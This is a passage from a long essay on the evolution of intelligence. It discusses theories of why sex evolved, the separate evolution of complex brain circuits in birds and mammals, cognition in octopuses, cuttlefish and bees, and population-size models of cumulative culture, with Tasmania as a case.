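That is about 3% after five generations and 51% after ten, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. After twenty generations it is 99.9%.

The calculation assumes that cloned young survive as well as sexually produced young and that fathers contribute only genes. Where fathers help feed the young, a female without a mate may raise fewer, so the disadvantage of producing males is smaller. The first sexual organisms may not have had this disadvantage. In many single-celled eukaryotes, the two partners are the same size and contribute equally, so there are no males. The twofold cost is therefore mainly a puzzle about why sex persists in animals, which is a separate question from how sex originated.

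### What may repay the cost

One benefit of sex is getting rid of harmful mutations. A cloned daughter inherits all of her mother's mutations and may add new ones. If the lineage with the fewest mutations happens to die out, a clonal population can rarely recreate it, so harmful mutations accumulate step by step, a process geneticists call Muller's ratchet. With sex, if each parent has a single harmful mutation, in one copy of a different gene, a quarter of their offspring on average will inherit neither. *Sexual reproduction and genetic exchange in parasitic protists* notes that microbes with enormous populations may not need this protection, because selection is more effective in them.

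Sex can also bring good mutations together. Without it, two lineages with different useful mutations compete until one replaces the other, unless one of them acquires the other's mutation independently. In 2016 Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai reported that sexual yeast populations adapted faster than asexual ones over about 1,000 generations. Harmful mutations often spread in the asexual populations because they shared a genome with a useful one, whereas sex separated the two. Yeast has no males, however, so the experiment did not test whether these benefits could outweigh the twofold cost of males.

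Sexual reproduction may have a more immediate benefit in helping hosts resist parasites. Parasites adapt to the most common hosts, so offspring with rare combinations of genes have an advantage. Levi Morran and colleagues tested this idea in 2011 with a roundworm and a bacterium that kills it. When the bacteria could evolve along with the worms, populations of worms that could only fertilise themselves went extinct within 20 generations, but populations of worms that mated with each other survived. This is good evidence that mixing genes can help against an evolving parasite. However, the experiment tested self-fertilisation rather than cloning, and not every species has parasites this dangerous.

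These benefits may work together, and none is generally accepted as the explanation for sex in all eukaryotes. In 2010 Adi Livnat and colleagues argued that sex favours genes that work well with many other genes, because it keeps reshuffling them. Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave this as a motivation for dropout, a method that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the remaining units cannot rely on particular other units.

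### Was sex an accident?

Almost all eukaryotes reproduce sexually or descend from ancestors that did. *Diversity of Modes of Reproduction and Sex Determination Systems in Invertebrates* cites genes for meiosis and fertilisation found in most eukaryotic lineages, from single-celled algae to animals. This suggests that sex in this form arose once, in or before the common ancestor of eukaryotes. *Meiosis-associated expression patterns during starvation-induced cell fusion in the protist Fisculla terrestris* also describes an early origin as likely, but notes that many single-celled groups remain poorly studied.

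An essay in The Conversation counts sex and complex cells as two of seven improbable steps towards intelligence. In its example, where each step has a 10% chance, all seven occur on only one habitable planet in 10 million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also treated sex as a separate step and dated it to 1.2 billion years ago. But if the common ancestor of eukaryotes was sexual, sex is at least as old as that ancestor, which Kay and colleagues place about half a billion years earlier. Sex may even have been a consequence of the complex cell, in which case counting the two as independent improbable steps underestimates how likely intelligence was.

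In *Genome expansion in early eukaryotes drove the transition from lateral gene transfer to meiosis*, Colnaghi, Lane and Pomiankowski (2020) modelled one way that larger genomes could have led to sexual reproduction. Bacteria can replace damaged genes by taking up short pieces of DNA from their surroundings. The benefit falls quickly as the genome grows, because each piece covers a smaller share of it. In the model, a large genome can avoid decay only by exchanging stretches of DNA comparable in length to the whole genome, as happens in meiosis. This would make something like sex a likely result of larger genomes, though a model cannot rule out that early eukaryotes had another solution.

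Prokaryotes also had much of what sex required. They take up DNA from their surroundings and exchange it directly between cells or through viruses. According to *Evolution, Development, and the Incoherence of Sex*, some archaea even fuse partially and swap chromosomes, and important parts of the machinery are related to those in eukaryotes. *Uniting sex and eukaryote origins in an emerging oxygenic world* proposes that eukaryotic sex developed from this kind of archaeal mating. *Eukaryotic Recombinases Duplicated After Divergence From Known Asgard Archaeal RadA* (Matsuo, Novák Vanclová and colleagues, 2025) shows that the eukaryotic enzymes for exchanging DNA duplicated only after their lineage had separated from known Asgard archaea. Some of the exchange machinery is thus much older than meiosis. If another lineage on Earth used it to evolve sex again, that would be parallelism, and it would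 be weak evidence about a planet with different genetics.

Some animals reproduce without sex. Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that live in ponds and damp moss, include hundreds of species with no confirmed males. Biologists long believed that they had been asexual for tens of millions of years, but more recent genetic studies have found signs that some of them exchange genes with one another. Rotifers may also avoid some of the usual harms of asexuality by taking up genes from other organisms and by drying out, which can rid them of deadly fungi. Most other asexual animals belong to young lineages with sexual relatives, which suggests that animals can lose sex easily but that asexual lineages rarely last.

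Some way of mixing genes is probably common wherever genomes accumulate damage. Meiosis, with two parents contributing equal shares, may be only one of many ways to do it.

### Sex and the human mind

Animals can have working brains without reproducing sexually. Several species of whiptail lizard consist entirely of females that reproduce without fertilisation, and they still hunt and escape predators. But they inherited their brains from sexual ancestors, so we cannot infer from them whether brains could have evolved without sex. Sex may have contributed to brain evolution by helping animals with large genomes and small populations to adapt. Some biologists and psychologists also attribute particular features of the human mind to sexual reproduction.

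Charles Darwin called the competition for mates sexual selection and used it to explain traits like the peacock's tail, which attract partners but do not help their owners survive. In *The Mating Mind* (2000), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that human language, art, music and humour evolved partly as courtship displays. On his account, a good story or joke is evidence of a healthy brain, which depends on many genes.

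Experiments suggest that animals can choose mates for their abilities. In a 2019 study, Jiani Chen and colleagues took male budgerigars that females had passed over and trained them to open difficult food boxes. The females spent more time with these males after watching them open the boxes. People in many cultures also say they want an intelligent partner. But a preference today does not show that intelligence evolved because of it, since intelligence is useful for many other things. Elaborate ornaments also usually differ between the sexes, whereas men and women have similar average intelligence. Miller replies that both sexes were choosy, which is possible but makes the theory harder to test. Courtship may have shaped how people use their minds without being the main reason those minds evolved.

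The evidence about kinship is stronger, but it points to a more limited role for sex. In 1964 William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if rB > C, where r measures how closely the two animals are related, B is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and C is the number the helper loses. For full siblings in a species like ours, r is ½, so the relative must gain more than twice what the helper loses. Ground squirrels fit the theory, since females with relatives nearby give more alarm calls. However, helping evolves more easily between clones, for which r is 1. Some aphid clones include sterile soldiers that die defending the others. Helping relatives therefore does not require sex. Sex adds partial relatedness, which gives family members some interests in common and others in conflict. Animals in such families can gain from telling close relatives from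 distant ones.

Parental care does not need sex either, as a mother could look after cloned young just as well. Sex does mean there are two parents, who may share the work or leave it to each other. Care may matter a great deal for brains, because a large brain uses a lot of energy while growing and young animals cannot yet find much food. In 2023 Michael Griesser and colleagues compared more than 1,000 bird species and found larger brains, relative to body size, in those whose parents provided more food for their young. The comparison cannot fully establish whether larger brains or more feeding by parents came first, but it fits the long childhoods of humans and other apes. Octopuses are an exception, because their mothers usually die around the time the eggs hatch and the young have to find their own food from the start.

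## The separate evolution of brains in birds, mammals and octopuses

Some birds can do things biologists once expected only of apes, although birds and mammals last shared an ancestor, a lizard-like animal, about 320 million years ago. No trace of that animal's brain survives. If it already had the circuits that support complex thought, birds and mammals are a single case of intelligence. If not, they are two cases, and birds are the more informative one because of the observation selection effect, which is that observers must belong to a lineage that evolved intelligence, however rarely that happens.

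New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same as a chimp with a 400-gram brain". His comparison can be true of only a few bird species, but a small brain can hold a lot of neurons. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion in a raven's pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. A capuchin monkey's brain is nearly four times as heavy but has about the same number of neurons in its pallium.

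### The dispute between Karten and Puelles

Most of a mammal's pallium is neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, and early anatomists took this as a sign that most bird behaviour was reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains and found a circuit like the neocortex's in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge, or DVR. In both circuits, signals from the senses pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to input neurons. Integrator neurons then combine the information, and output neurons send the results to other parts of the brain. In the neocortex, these three types of neuron are arranged in layers. Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor.

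Luis Puelles later studied embryos and argued the opposite, that the neocortex and the DVR must have evolved separately because they grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. The neocortex grows from the dorsal (upper) part and the DVR from the ventral (lower) part. In mammals, the ventral part mostly becomes the amygdala, which is important for emotion, and an area that processes smells. Birds also have a second three-station circuit, in a region called the hyperpallium, which grows from the dorsal part, as the neocortex does.

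For decades, some biologists compared the adult brain circuits of birds and mammals, while others compared their embryos. Some used the embryonic evidence to argue that the similarities were inherited from a common ancestor. In *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, Suzuki and Hirata (2014) proposed that this ancestor already had several of the neuron types now found in the neocortex, and that mammals and birds later arranged them differently.

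### Three studies of the chicken brain

In February 2025 *Science* published three studies that combined the two kinds of evidence. The first, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025), came from Fernando García-Moreno's laboratory. The researchers injected chick, mouse and gecko embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, which marks the neurons that form soon afterwards. By injecting different embryos on different days, they could work out the order in which the stations of each circuit formed.

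In the mouse neocortex, other neurons form before the input neurons, and the integrators of the upper layers form last. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), the input neurons form first, and the last neurons to form do not join the circuit. In the chick's hyperpallium, neurons that formed on the same day settled in all three stations of the circuit, so it follows neither pattern. Geckos also have two circuits. Their DVR develops in the same order as the chick's, but in their dorsal cortex the output neurons form first, as in mammals. The gecko results come from eight embryos, too few for statistical tests.

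The researchers also compared which genes were active in early-forming neurons from chicks and mice. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, differed greatly between the species. A computer sorted these cells by similarity into six groups, and in four of them more than 85% of the cells came from a single species. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen signals, formed four groups, and both species were well represented in each. The one clear match among the excitatory neurons was a type from the mesopallium, a region in the middle of the bird pallium, which resembled neurons from the deep layers of the mouse neocortex and areas beside it.

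In the second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) mapped the cell types of the whole chicken pallium and compared them with those of mice, lizards and turtles. Nearly all the inhibitory types had a counterpart in the mouse, though not always in the same place. One type, found only in a small part of the amygdala in mammals, is spread throughout the chicken's pallium. The excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were also similar across species, but most other excitatory neurons had diverged. The input neurons of the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) do the same job as the neocortex's input layer, but their gene activity was closer to that of neurons in the mouse's smell-processing area. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that birds may have adapted an older type of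 smell neuron to process other senses.

Zaremba and colleagues also found convergence inside a single brain. Neurons in the hyperpallium and in the nidopallium, a large part of the DVR, come from different parts of the embryo and are still easy to tell apart shortly before hatching. By adulthood some of them are almost indistinguishable. The researchers suspect that the many sensory signals arriving after hatching make these neurons alike, because they have similar functions. If so, adult cells can resemble each other closely without a common origin, which is a reason for caution about Karten's method.

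The third team, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), studied enhancers, stretches of DNA that act as switches for genes. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, they trained neural networks to predict a brain cell's type from the DNA of its active switches. Networks trained on human or mouse cells could also classify inhibitory neurons and supporting cells from chickens, so the switches in these cells follow much the same rules in all three species. One switch within *FOXP2*, a gene involved in learning skills such as speech, is 94.9% identical in mice and chickens. The researchers attached the chicken version to a gene for a glowing protein and put it into mice. Like the mouse version, it switched the gene on in the striatum, which helps to select movements.

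The switches of excitatory neurons had diverged more. Like the other two teams, Hecker and colleagues found that neurons of the bird mesopallium were most similar to those in the deep layers of the neocortex. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of either older theory, because the two kinds of neuron have different connections and are usually thought to come from different parts of the embryo.

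### What birds and mammals inherited

The circuits form at different times, in different places and from different excitatory cells, which is evidence of convergence. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues add that nobody has found such a circuit in amphibians, whose ancestors branched off earlier and which would be expected to have it if it were ancestral. The shared inhibitory neurons and enhancers are evidence of parallelism, because the circuits in both lineages evolved partly from the same inherited components. Hecker and colleagues think that the shared genetic programs probably date from the common ancestor, and that each lineage later modified them or put them to new uses. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, a study of turtles and geckos, concludes that this ancestor probably had all the main divisions of the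 pallium.

Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* compares the circuits of birds and mammals to the wings of birds and bats. Both kinds of wing evolved from front legs inherited from a common ancestor that could not fly. On this view, the ancestor also had a pallium and many of its cell types, but birds and mammals evolved the circuits separately.

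The ancestor may still have had the finished circuit, as Karten thought. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that an inherited circuit should keep developing in the same way, and they cite the cerebellum, which forms in the same order in mammals, birds and reptiles. But development can change while the adult structure stays much the same, and their gecko results give some reason to suspect that this happened in birds. If geckos and mammals both inherited the order in which their dorsal circuits form, the bird lineage must have lost that order, yet the bird hyperpallium has a three-station circuit.

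In the University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025), García-Moreno says that the neurons do not derive from a common ancestor, but the published paper includes the caveat that its methods cannot definitively rule out inheritance. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the basic connections and functions of the neocortex back to the first vertebrates, long before birds and mammals separated. Experts also disagree about which side of the old argument was right. Quanta Magazine reports that Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution at Columbia University, sided with Puelles, while Güntürkün thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas.

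The DVR and the neocortex now seem more likely to have evolved separately, though both built on much that birds and mammals inherited from a common ancestor. That makes birds a second case of complex brains, but only a partly independent one. Their circuits resemble those of mammals, which suggests that processing sensory signals in three stages works well, at least for an animal that starts with a vertebrate pallium.

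The match between the bird and mammal circuits is also inexact. According to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, integrator neurons send more signals back to the other two stations in birds than in mammals. Input neurons in the DVR also connect directly to the striatum, where birds use more sensory information from the pallium to choose movements than mammals do.

### The octopus nervous system

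Octopus brains evolved more independently of mammal brains than bird brains did. The octopus lineage separated from that of vertebrates at least 560 million years ago, and most of the octopus's mollusc relatives, such as clams and snails, have simple nervous systems. Biologists disagree about whether the common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had a central nerve cord. In 2018 José Martín-Durán and colleagues found that several kinds of worm lack the pattern of gene activity that lays out the nerve cords of both vertebrates and flies, which suggests that such cords evolved more than once.

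A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than twice as many as a rat. Roughly 350 million of them are in its arms. The central brain forms a ring around the gullet, with a large lobe behind each eye to process what the animal sees.

An octopus's arms can do a good deal without the brain. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the nerve connection between an arm and the brain, then stimulated the arm. It extended almost as an intact octopus's arm does when reaching, with a bend that travelled towards the tip. The brain therefore doesn't have to work out each detail of a movement, which would be difficult for eight arms that can bend anywhere. But it can still direct an arm using sight. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues gave octopuses a transparent maze to explore with one arm. The arm had to leave the water, so the octopuses could not find the food by taste. Most of them learned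 to guide the arm by sight.

Some parts of the octopus brain are more like those of other animals. The vertical lobe, which octopuses need to learn what to attack and what to leave alone, spreads signals from about 1.8 million incoming fibres across 25 million tiny neurons, then funnels them into about 65,000 output neurons. The mushroom bodies, where honeybees store many of their memories, follow a similar plan with far fewer cells. Spreading the signals helps keep similar memories apart, because similar sights or smells can activate different sets of small neurons. Octopuses and insects may have evolved this plan separately, although some biologists suspect it has a common origin.

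In 2015 Caroline Albertin and colleagues found 168 protocadherin genes in an octopus, more than twice as many as mammals have. These genes encode proteins that help neurons recognise one another. The common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates already had genes of this family, and the family expanded independently in each lineage, so this is a case of parallelism even though the two are only distantly related.

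### What octopuses can do

Octopuses unscrew jars, escape from tanks and learn to tell shapes apart. In 2009 Julian Finn and colleagues described veined octopuses in Indonesia that dug up coconut shell halves, carried them across the sea floor and later hid inside them. The researchers counted this as tool use because carrying a shell makes walking awkward and gives the octopus little protection until it shelters inside. It isn't clear that the octopus foresees this benefit, because evolution could have given the species an urge to collect shells.

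Laboratory evidence for octopus intelligence is more limited than the animal's reputation suggests. When Peter Dews tried to train three octopuses to pull a lever for food in 1959, two worked it fairly steadily, but the third broke it. Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson reported play in 1999 after two of eight octopuses repeatedly squirted water at a floating bottle. In the best-known experiment, from 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto let untrained octopuses watch trained ones attack either a red ball or a white one. The observers mostly attacked the same ball. Learning by watching others would be surprising in an animal that lives alone, and critics questioned both the method and the conclusion. Watching may only have drawn the observers' attention to one ball, without teaching them that attacking it brought a reward.

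Many studies also use animals caught in the wild, whose earlier learning is unknown, and stories of escapes come from aquariums with uncontrolled conditions. An octopus may also fail a test because it is uninterested or about to die, since many species live for only a year or two. Better-controlled work on cuttlefish, close relatives of octopuses, gives firmer support. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues found that six cuttlefish would ignore a piece of prawn they could eat immediately and wait for live shrimp, which they preferred. The longest each animal would wait ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Those that waited longest also learned fastest when the researchers switched which of two signals led to food.

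### Sameness and difference in bees

A honeybee has only about a million neurons. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to fly into a Y-shaped maze past a coloured sign and then choose between two arms, one marked with the same colour and the other with a different colour. Sugar was always in the matching arm. When the researchers replaced the colours with striped patterns that the bees had not seen in training, the bees still chose correctly at a rate well above chance. Bees trained with smells could apply the rule to colours, and others learned to choose whichever sign was different. Because the rule carried over to new signs and to another sense, the researchers concluded that bees can grasp sameness and difference.

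A simpler mechanism might be enough. In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues built a computer model of the relevant parts of a bee's brain in which neurons responded more weakly to something they had just encountered. The model learned to choose whatever produced a weak response, or a strong one, and so passed the test with new signs without a separate concept of sameness. Success in the maze is therefore not enough to establish that bees have such a concept, though real bees may work differently from the model.

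In 2020 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues let bumblebees see but not touch cubes and balls under a clear cover, with sugar at one shape and a bitter liquid at the other. Later, in the dark, the bees could pick out the rewarded shape by touch, so they must have stored something about it that they could use with either sense. This is stronger evidence than success in some easier tests, which similarity between objects could also explain.

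### Whether neurons evolved twice

The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver objects to calling the intelligence of octopuses, bees and people convergent, partly because they all inherited neurons from the same ancestor. Comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs, may have evolved neurons separately. They hunt with a net of neurons but no brain.

In 2014 Leonid Moroz and colleagues reported that a comb jelly lacked many of the genes that other animals use to build neurons, and apparently did not use common signalling chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine. In 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues found that neurons in a young comb jelly's nerve net were fused together, while most neurons in other animals are separate cells that communicate across small gaps. Both findings are consistent with neurons having evolved independently in comb jellies, though the differences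 could also have built up over a very long time after comb jellies split from other animals.

The argument depends partly on whether comb jellies or sponges branched off first from the other animals. Sponges have no neurons, so if comb jellies branched off first, either neurons evolved twice or the sponges' ancestors lost them. A 2023 study by Darrin Schultz and colleagues of how genes are grouped on chromosomes supported this order. But in 2025 Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King concluded from a large comparison of genes that sponges branched off first, in which case neurons could easily have evolved once, after that split. Comb jelly neurons also contain small signalling proteins similar to those in other animals. The evidence does not yet settle whether comb jelly neurons evolved separately.

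If neurons did evolve twice, their evolution is less likely to have been one of the very improbable steps towards intelligence. Comb jellies would also show that neurons need not lead to a brain, since they have had neurons for more than 500 million years and still have only a nerve net.

### What has evolved repeatedly

Of about 30 major groups of animals, Coombs and Trestman identify three with complex brains, namely the vertebrates, the arthropods and the cephalopods. The vertebrates are a poor guide to how likely such brains were to evolve, because of the observation selection effect. The other two groups suggest that complex brains are neither a unique accident nor common to most animal lineages, though two cases from one planet cannot support a precise estimate.

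The same few abilities turn up in all of these groups, in brains with very different layouts:

| | Birds | Octopuses and cuttlefish | Bees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object perception | Magpies search for food that they have seen someone hide | Octopuses tell shapes apart by sight | Bumblebees recognise by touch a shape they have only seen |
| Flexible learning | Ravens pick out a tool that they will need later | Cuttlefish adjust when a different signal leads to food | Honeybees apply a matching rule to new patterns |
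| Tool use | New Caledonian crows make hooks | Veined octopuses carry coconut shells for shelter | Asian honeybees put dung around the nest entrance, which keeps hornets away |
| Design of the nervous system | Dense clusters of neurons in the pallium | A ring-shaped brain, with most neurons in the arms | About a million neurons, with many memories stored in the mushroom bodies |

The evidence is strongest for object perception and flexible learning. An animal that moves about, hunts or forages has to deal with separate objects and with food that changes location, whatever its ancestry. Tool use is a looser category. A crow that shapes a hook for a particular hole can adjust to a new problem, but the bees' use of dung may be a fixed response to hornets. None of these animals has shown anything close to human language or science.

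### Similar performance and similar experience

Two animals can pass the same test in different ways, as the model of the bee brain suggests. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found that ravens would choose a tool, keep it for up to 17 hours and then use it to open a box of food. The ravens may have been planning, but Johan Lind showed in a 2018 simulation that an animal could make such choices without imagining the future, simply because the tool had become valuable to it during training. Researchers can sometimes distinguish between these explanations with further tests, such as checking whether the animal chooses sensibly when the useful object has never brought a reward.

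Even if two animals used the same method, this would not show that they had similar experiences. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual part of the neocortex, say that they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can point to objects there far more accurately than chance. Since a person can locate an object without any reported experience of seeing it, an octopus's or a bee's success in locating one does not by itself show that the animal has such an experience. Failing such tests does not show that an animal has no experiences either, since a newborn baby would fail nearly all of them and may still feel pain.

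Evidence of experience in birds is stronger when it connects behaviour to brain activity. In 2020 Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained two crows to signal whether they had seen a flash so faint that they often missed it. The activity of some neurons in the pallium matched the crow's answer rather than the flash itself, as some activity in the primate brain matches what a monkey or person reports seeing. This makes it more plausible that crows have visual experiences, but the inference still depends on assuming that this kind of activity goes with experience in birds as it does in people.

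The assumption is easier to defend for crows, whose brain circuits are somewhat like a mammal's, than for octopuses. There is some evidence that octopuses feel pain. In 2021 Robyn Crook injected octopuses with a small amount of acid and found that they later avoided the chamber where this had happened. Injured octopuses also came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, but uninjured ones did not. A simple reflex cannot explain this, because the animals had to remember the place and choose between it and another. But if an octopus feels pain only when signals reach its brain, it may feel much less of what its arms are doing than a person feels of what their hands are doing.

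## Cumulative culture and language

Birds, octopuses and bees all learn, but most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Cumulative culture lets people build on what earlier generations discovered, eventually developing practices that nobody could have invented alone in a lifetime, such as making steel knives or computers.

### How skills accumulate and disappear

Cumulative culture needs copying accurate enough to preserve a skill, and occasional changes that improve it. Researchers often compare it to a ratchet, which turns forwards without slipping back. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that populations do lose skills when too few people learn from one another.

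In his model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than that person, because they misunderstand something or miss a detail. The typical shortfall is α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. Learners also differ from one another, by an amount that depends on β, so a few do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be, and the next generation copies that person. The average change in skill per generation is:

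Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich chose for the learners' results. Skill improves only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β, for example, the threshold is about 1,700 learners. With 4,000 learners, the skill improves by 0.87β per generation, but with 1,000 it declines by 0.52β. An easier skill, for which α is only six times β, needs only about 230 learners, so it would improve in both populations.

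Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, and Henrich estimates that about 800 of them would have been learning any given skill. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and fishhooks. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools, which Henrich considers easier to learn to make, became slightly finer over the same period.

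Some archaeologists think that the Tasmanians gave up things they no longer needed. Grease may keep out the cold as well as clothes do, and people with plenty of seals and seabirds may not have needed fish. Henrich offers the foragers of Tierra del Fuego as a counterexample. They lived on similar foods in a colder place, but they kept nets, bows and sewn clothing, and made arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

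Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which is harder. Vaesen and colleagues also found that group size stops mattering if learners copy only their parents, or whatever most people do. They reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex technology, and six found no effect of population size.

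Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that the original model allowed for copying parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, the change in skill is p times as large, so gains and losses are slower, but the threshold stays the same unless p is zero. They add that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census of one group may not capture. Laboratory experiments support them. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at keeping the more complicated design.

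These experiments make Henrich's mechanism credible, but Tasmania is weak evidence that it ever caused a loss in a real society. Henrich left that case for another paper in his 2016 reply. Comparisons between societies will remain hard to interpret until researchers measure how much contact groups have with one another.

### Powell's argument that culture was the lucky step

Every list of hard steps that Mills and colleagues surveyed includes the origin of *Homo sapiens*, and Carter's list ended with a "final breakthrough in cerebral development". Rachell Powell, who thinks complex minds evolve readily, places the difficulty later, in cumulative culture. In her interview with Carroll, she suggests this culture needed perhaps 30 or 40 further adaptations, many of which evolved for unrelated reasons. For example, making complex tools takes skilled hands. Human ancestors probably began to walk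 upright because it used less energy than knuckle-walking, and they made little use of their free hands for millions of years.

Powell also argues that humans had language, imitation and close cooperation for perhaps hundreds of thousands of years before their technology began to accumulate quickly, and that for about 99% of their past they affected their surroundings no more than other social carnivores did. The human population was also small. Geneticists often put its long-term effective size at around 10,000, although this figure describes an idealised breeding population and the real one was probably larger. A species with so few members and so little effect on its surroundings could easily have died out.

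A long list of preconditions does not by itself make an outcome unlikely. If there were 30 and each had an independent 50% chance, all 30 would occur together about once in a billion tries. At 90% each, they would do so about 4% of the time. Nobody knows the real chances, or whether the preconditions were independent. Other combinations might also have worked, such as ones with a trunk or tentacles instead of hands.

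The long delay has other possible explanations. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, argue that small, isolated societies invent little and easily lose what they have, so people may have been capable of cumulative culture long before enough of them were in contact to sustain it. Accumulation may also have started earlier than Powell suggests. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. Until about 600,000 years ago the methods took at most seven steps, but some later ones took as many as 18. They think the longer methods had too many steps for people to have kept reinventing them independently.

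Powell doubts that an individual human is cleverer than a dolphin, and credits culture with most of the difference in what the two species achieve. A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues gives this view some support. They gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning from others. This suggests that humans specialise early in the kind of learning that culture depends on. Human adults might still do better than apes on the first set of problems, since children's reasoning develops for many more years.

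### Farming and writing

Once people had whatever cumulative culture requires, they seem to have invented farming several times. In 2014 Greger Larson and colleagues listed at least 11 regions where people seem to have domesticated plants or animals independently between about 12,000 and 4,000 years ago, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes. The first American farmers had no contact with those of Eurasia, so they cannot have borrowed the idea.

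*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, yet many peoples began farming within a few thousand years of one another. In 2001 Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger argued that the last ice age had made farming almost impossible. Temperatures could change sharply within decades, and the air held about a third less carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. From about 11,700 years ago the climate was warmer and much steadier. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because there is no sign that anyone farmed during an earlier warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago and lasted more than 10,000 years. People may have been too few then, or known too little about plants.

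Writing has fewer independent origins. People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, in China by about 1200 BC, and in Mesoamerica several centuries before the start of the common era. Egyptian writing is about as old as Mesopotamian and may be a fourth independent origin, although the Egyptians may have taken the idea from their neighbours. Even a large state may be able to do without writing. The Incas ruled an empire of perhaps 10 million people with knotted-cord records and, as far as anyone knows, no writing.

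Farming, and to a lesser extent writing, seem to follow fairly readily once people have language, cumulative culture and a stable climate. This does not weaken Powell's argument, because all the inventors belonged to one species and inherited the same kind of brain. Their repeated inventions are a cultural version of parallelism. They make it less plausible that a very unlikely step came after cumulative culture began, but they are not evidence about earlier steps. Without cumulative culture, farming can also fail to lead to anything further. Some ants have grown fungus for about 66 million years, and their methods have changed mainly through genetic evolution.

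### What animals learn from one another

If cumulative culture is rare, it may be because one of its components is rare. Two experiments published in 2024 suggest that some animals can learn from others a skill that they could not have invented alone, which many researchers thought only humans could do.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues gave bumblebees a box with sugar solution under a lid. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for a total of 36 or 72 hours, and no bee opened one. Training a bee took about two days and worked only when the researchers temporarily put sugar under the blue tab as well. They then let untrained bees forage alongside trained ones for up to 13.3 hours. Five of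 15 untrained bees learned to open the box without getting a reward for the first step.

Some chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia also learned from others a skill that none had worked out alone. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, built a machine that released food if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball inside and pushed the drawer shut. None of 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill. All 14 had watched another chimpanzee succeed at least nine times. Another chimpanzee, Renate, saw 406 successes but never solved the task herself.

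The result is hard to reconcile with the view that apes only reinvent what others in their group already do, but their ability to copy may still be narrow. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* describes four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary that failed to learn to make and use sharp stone tools under six different teaching conditions, though four animals are too few to represent a species.

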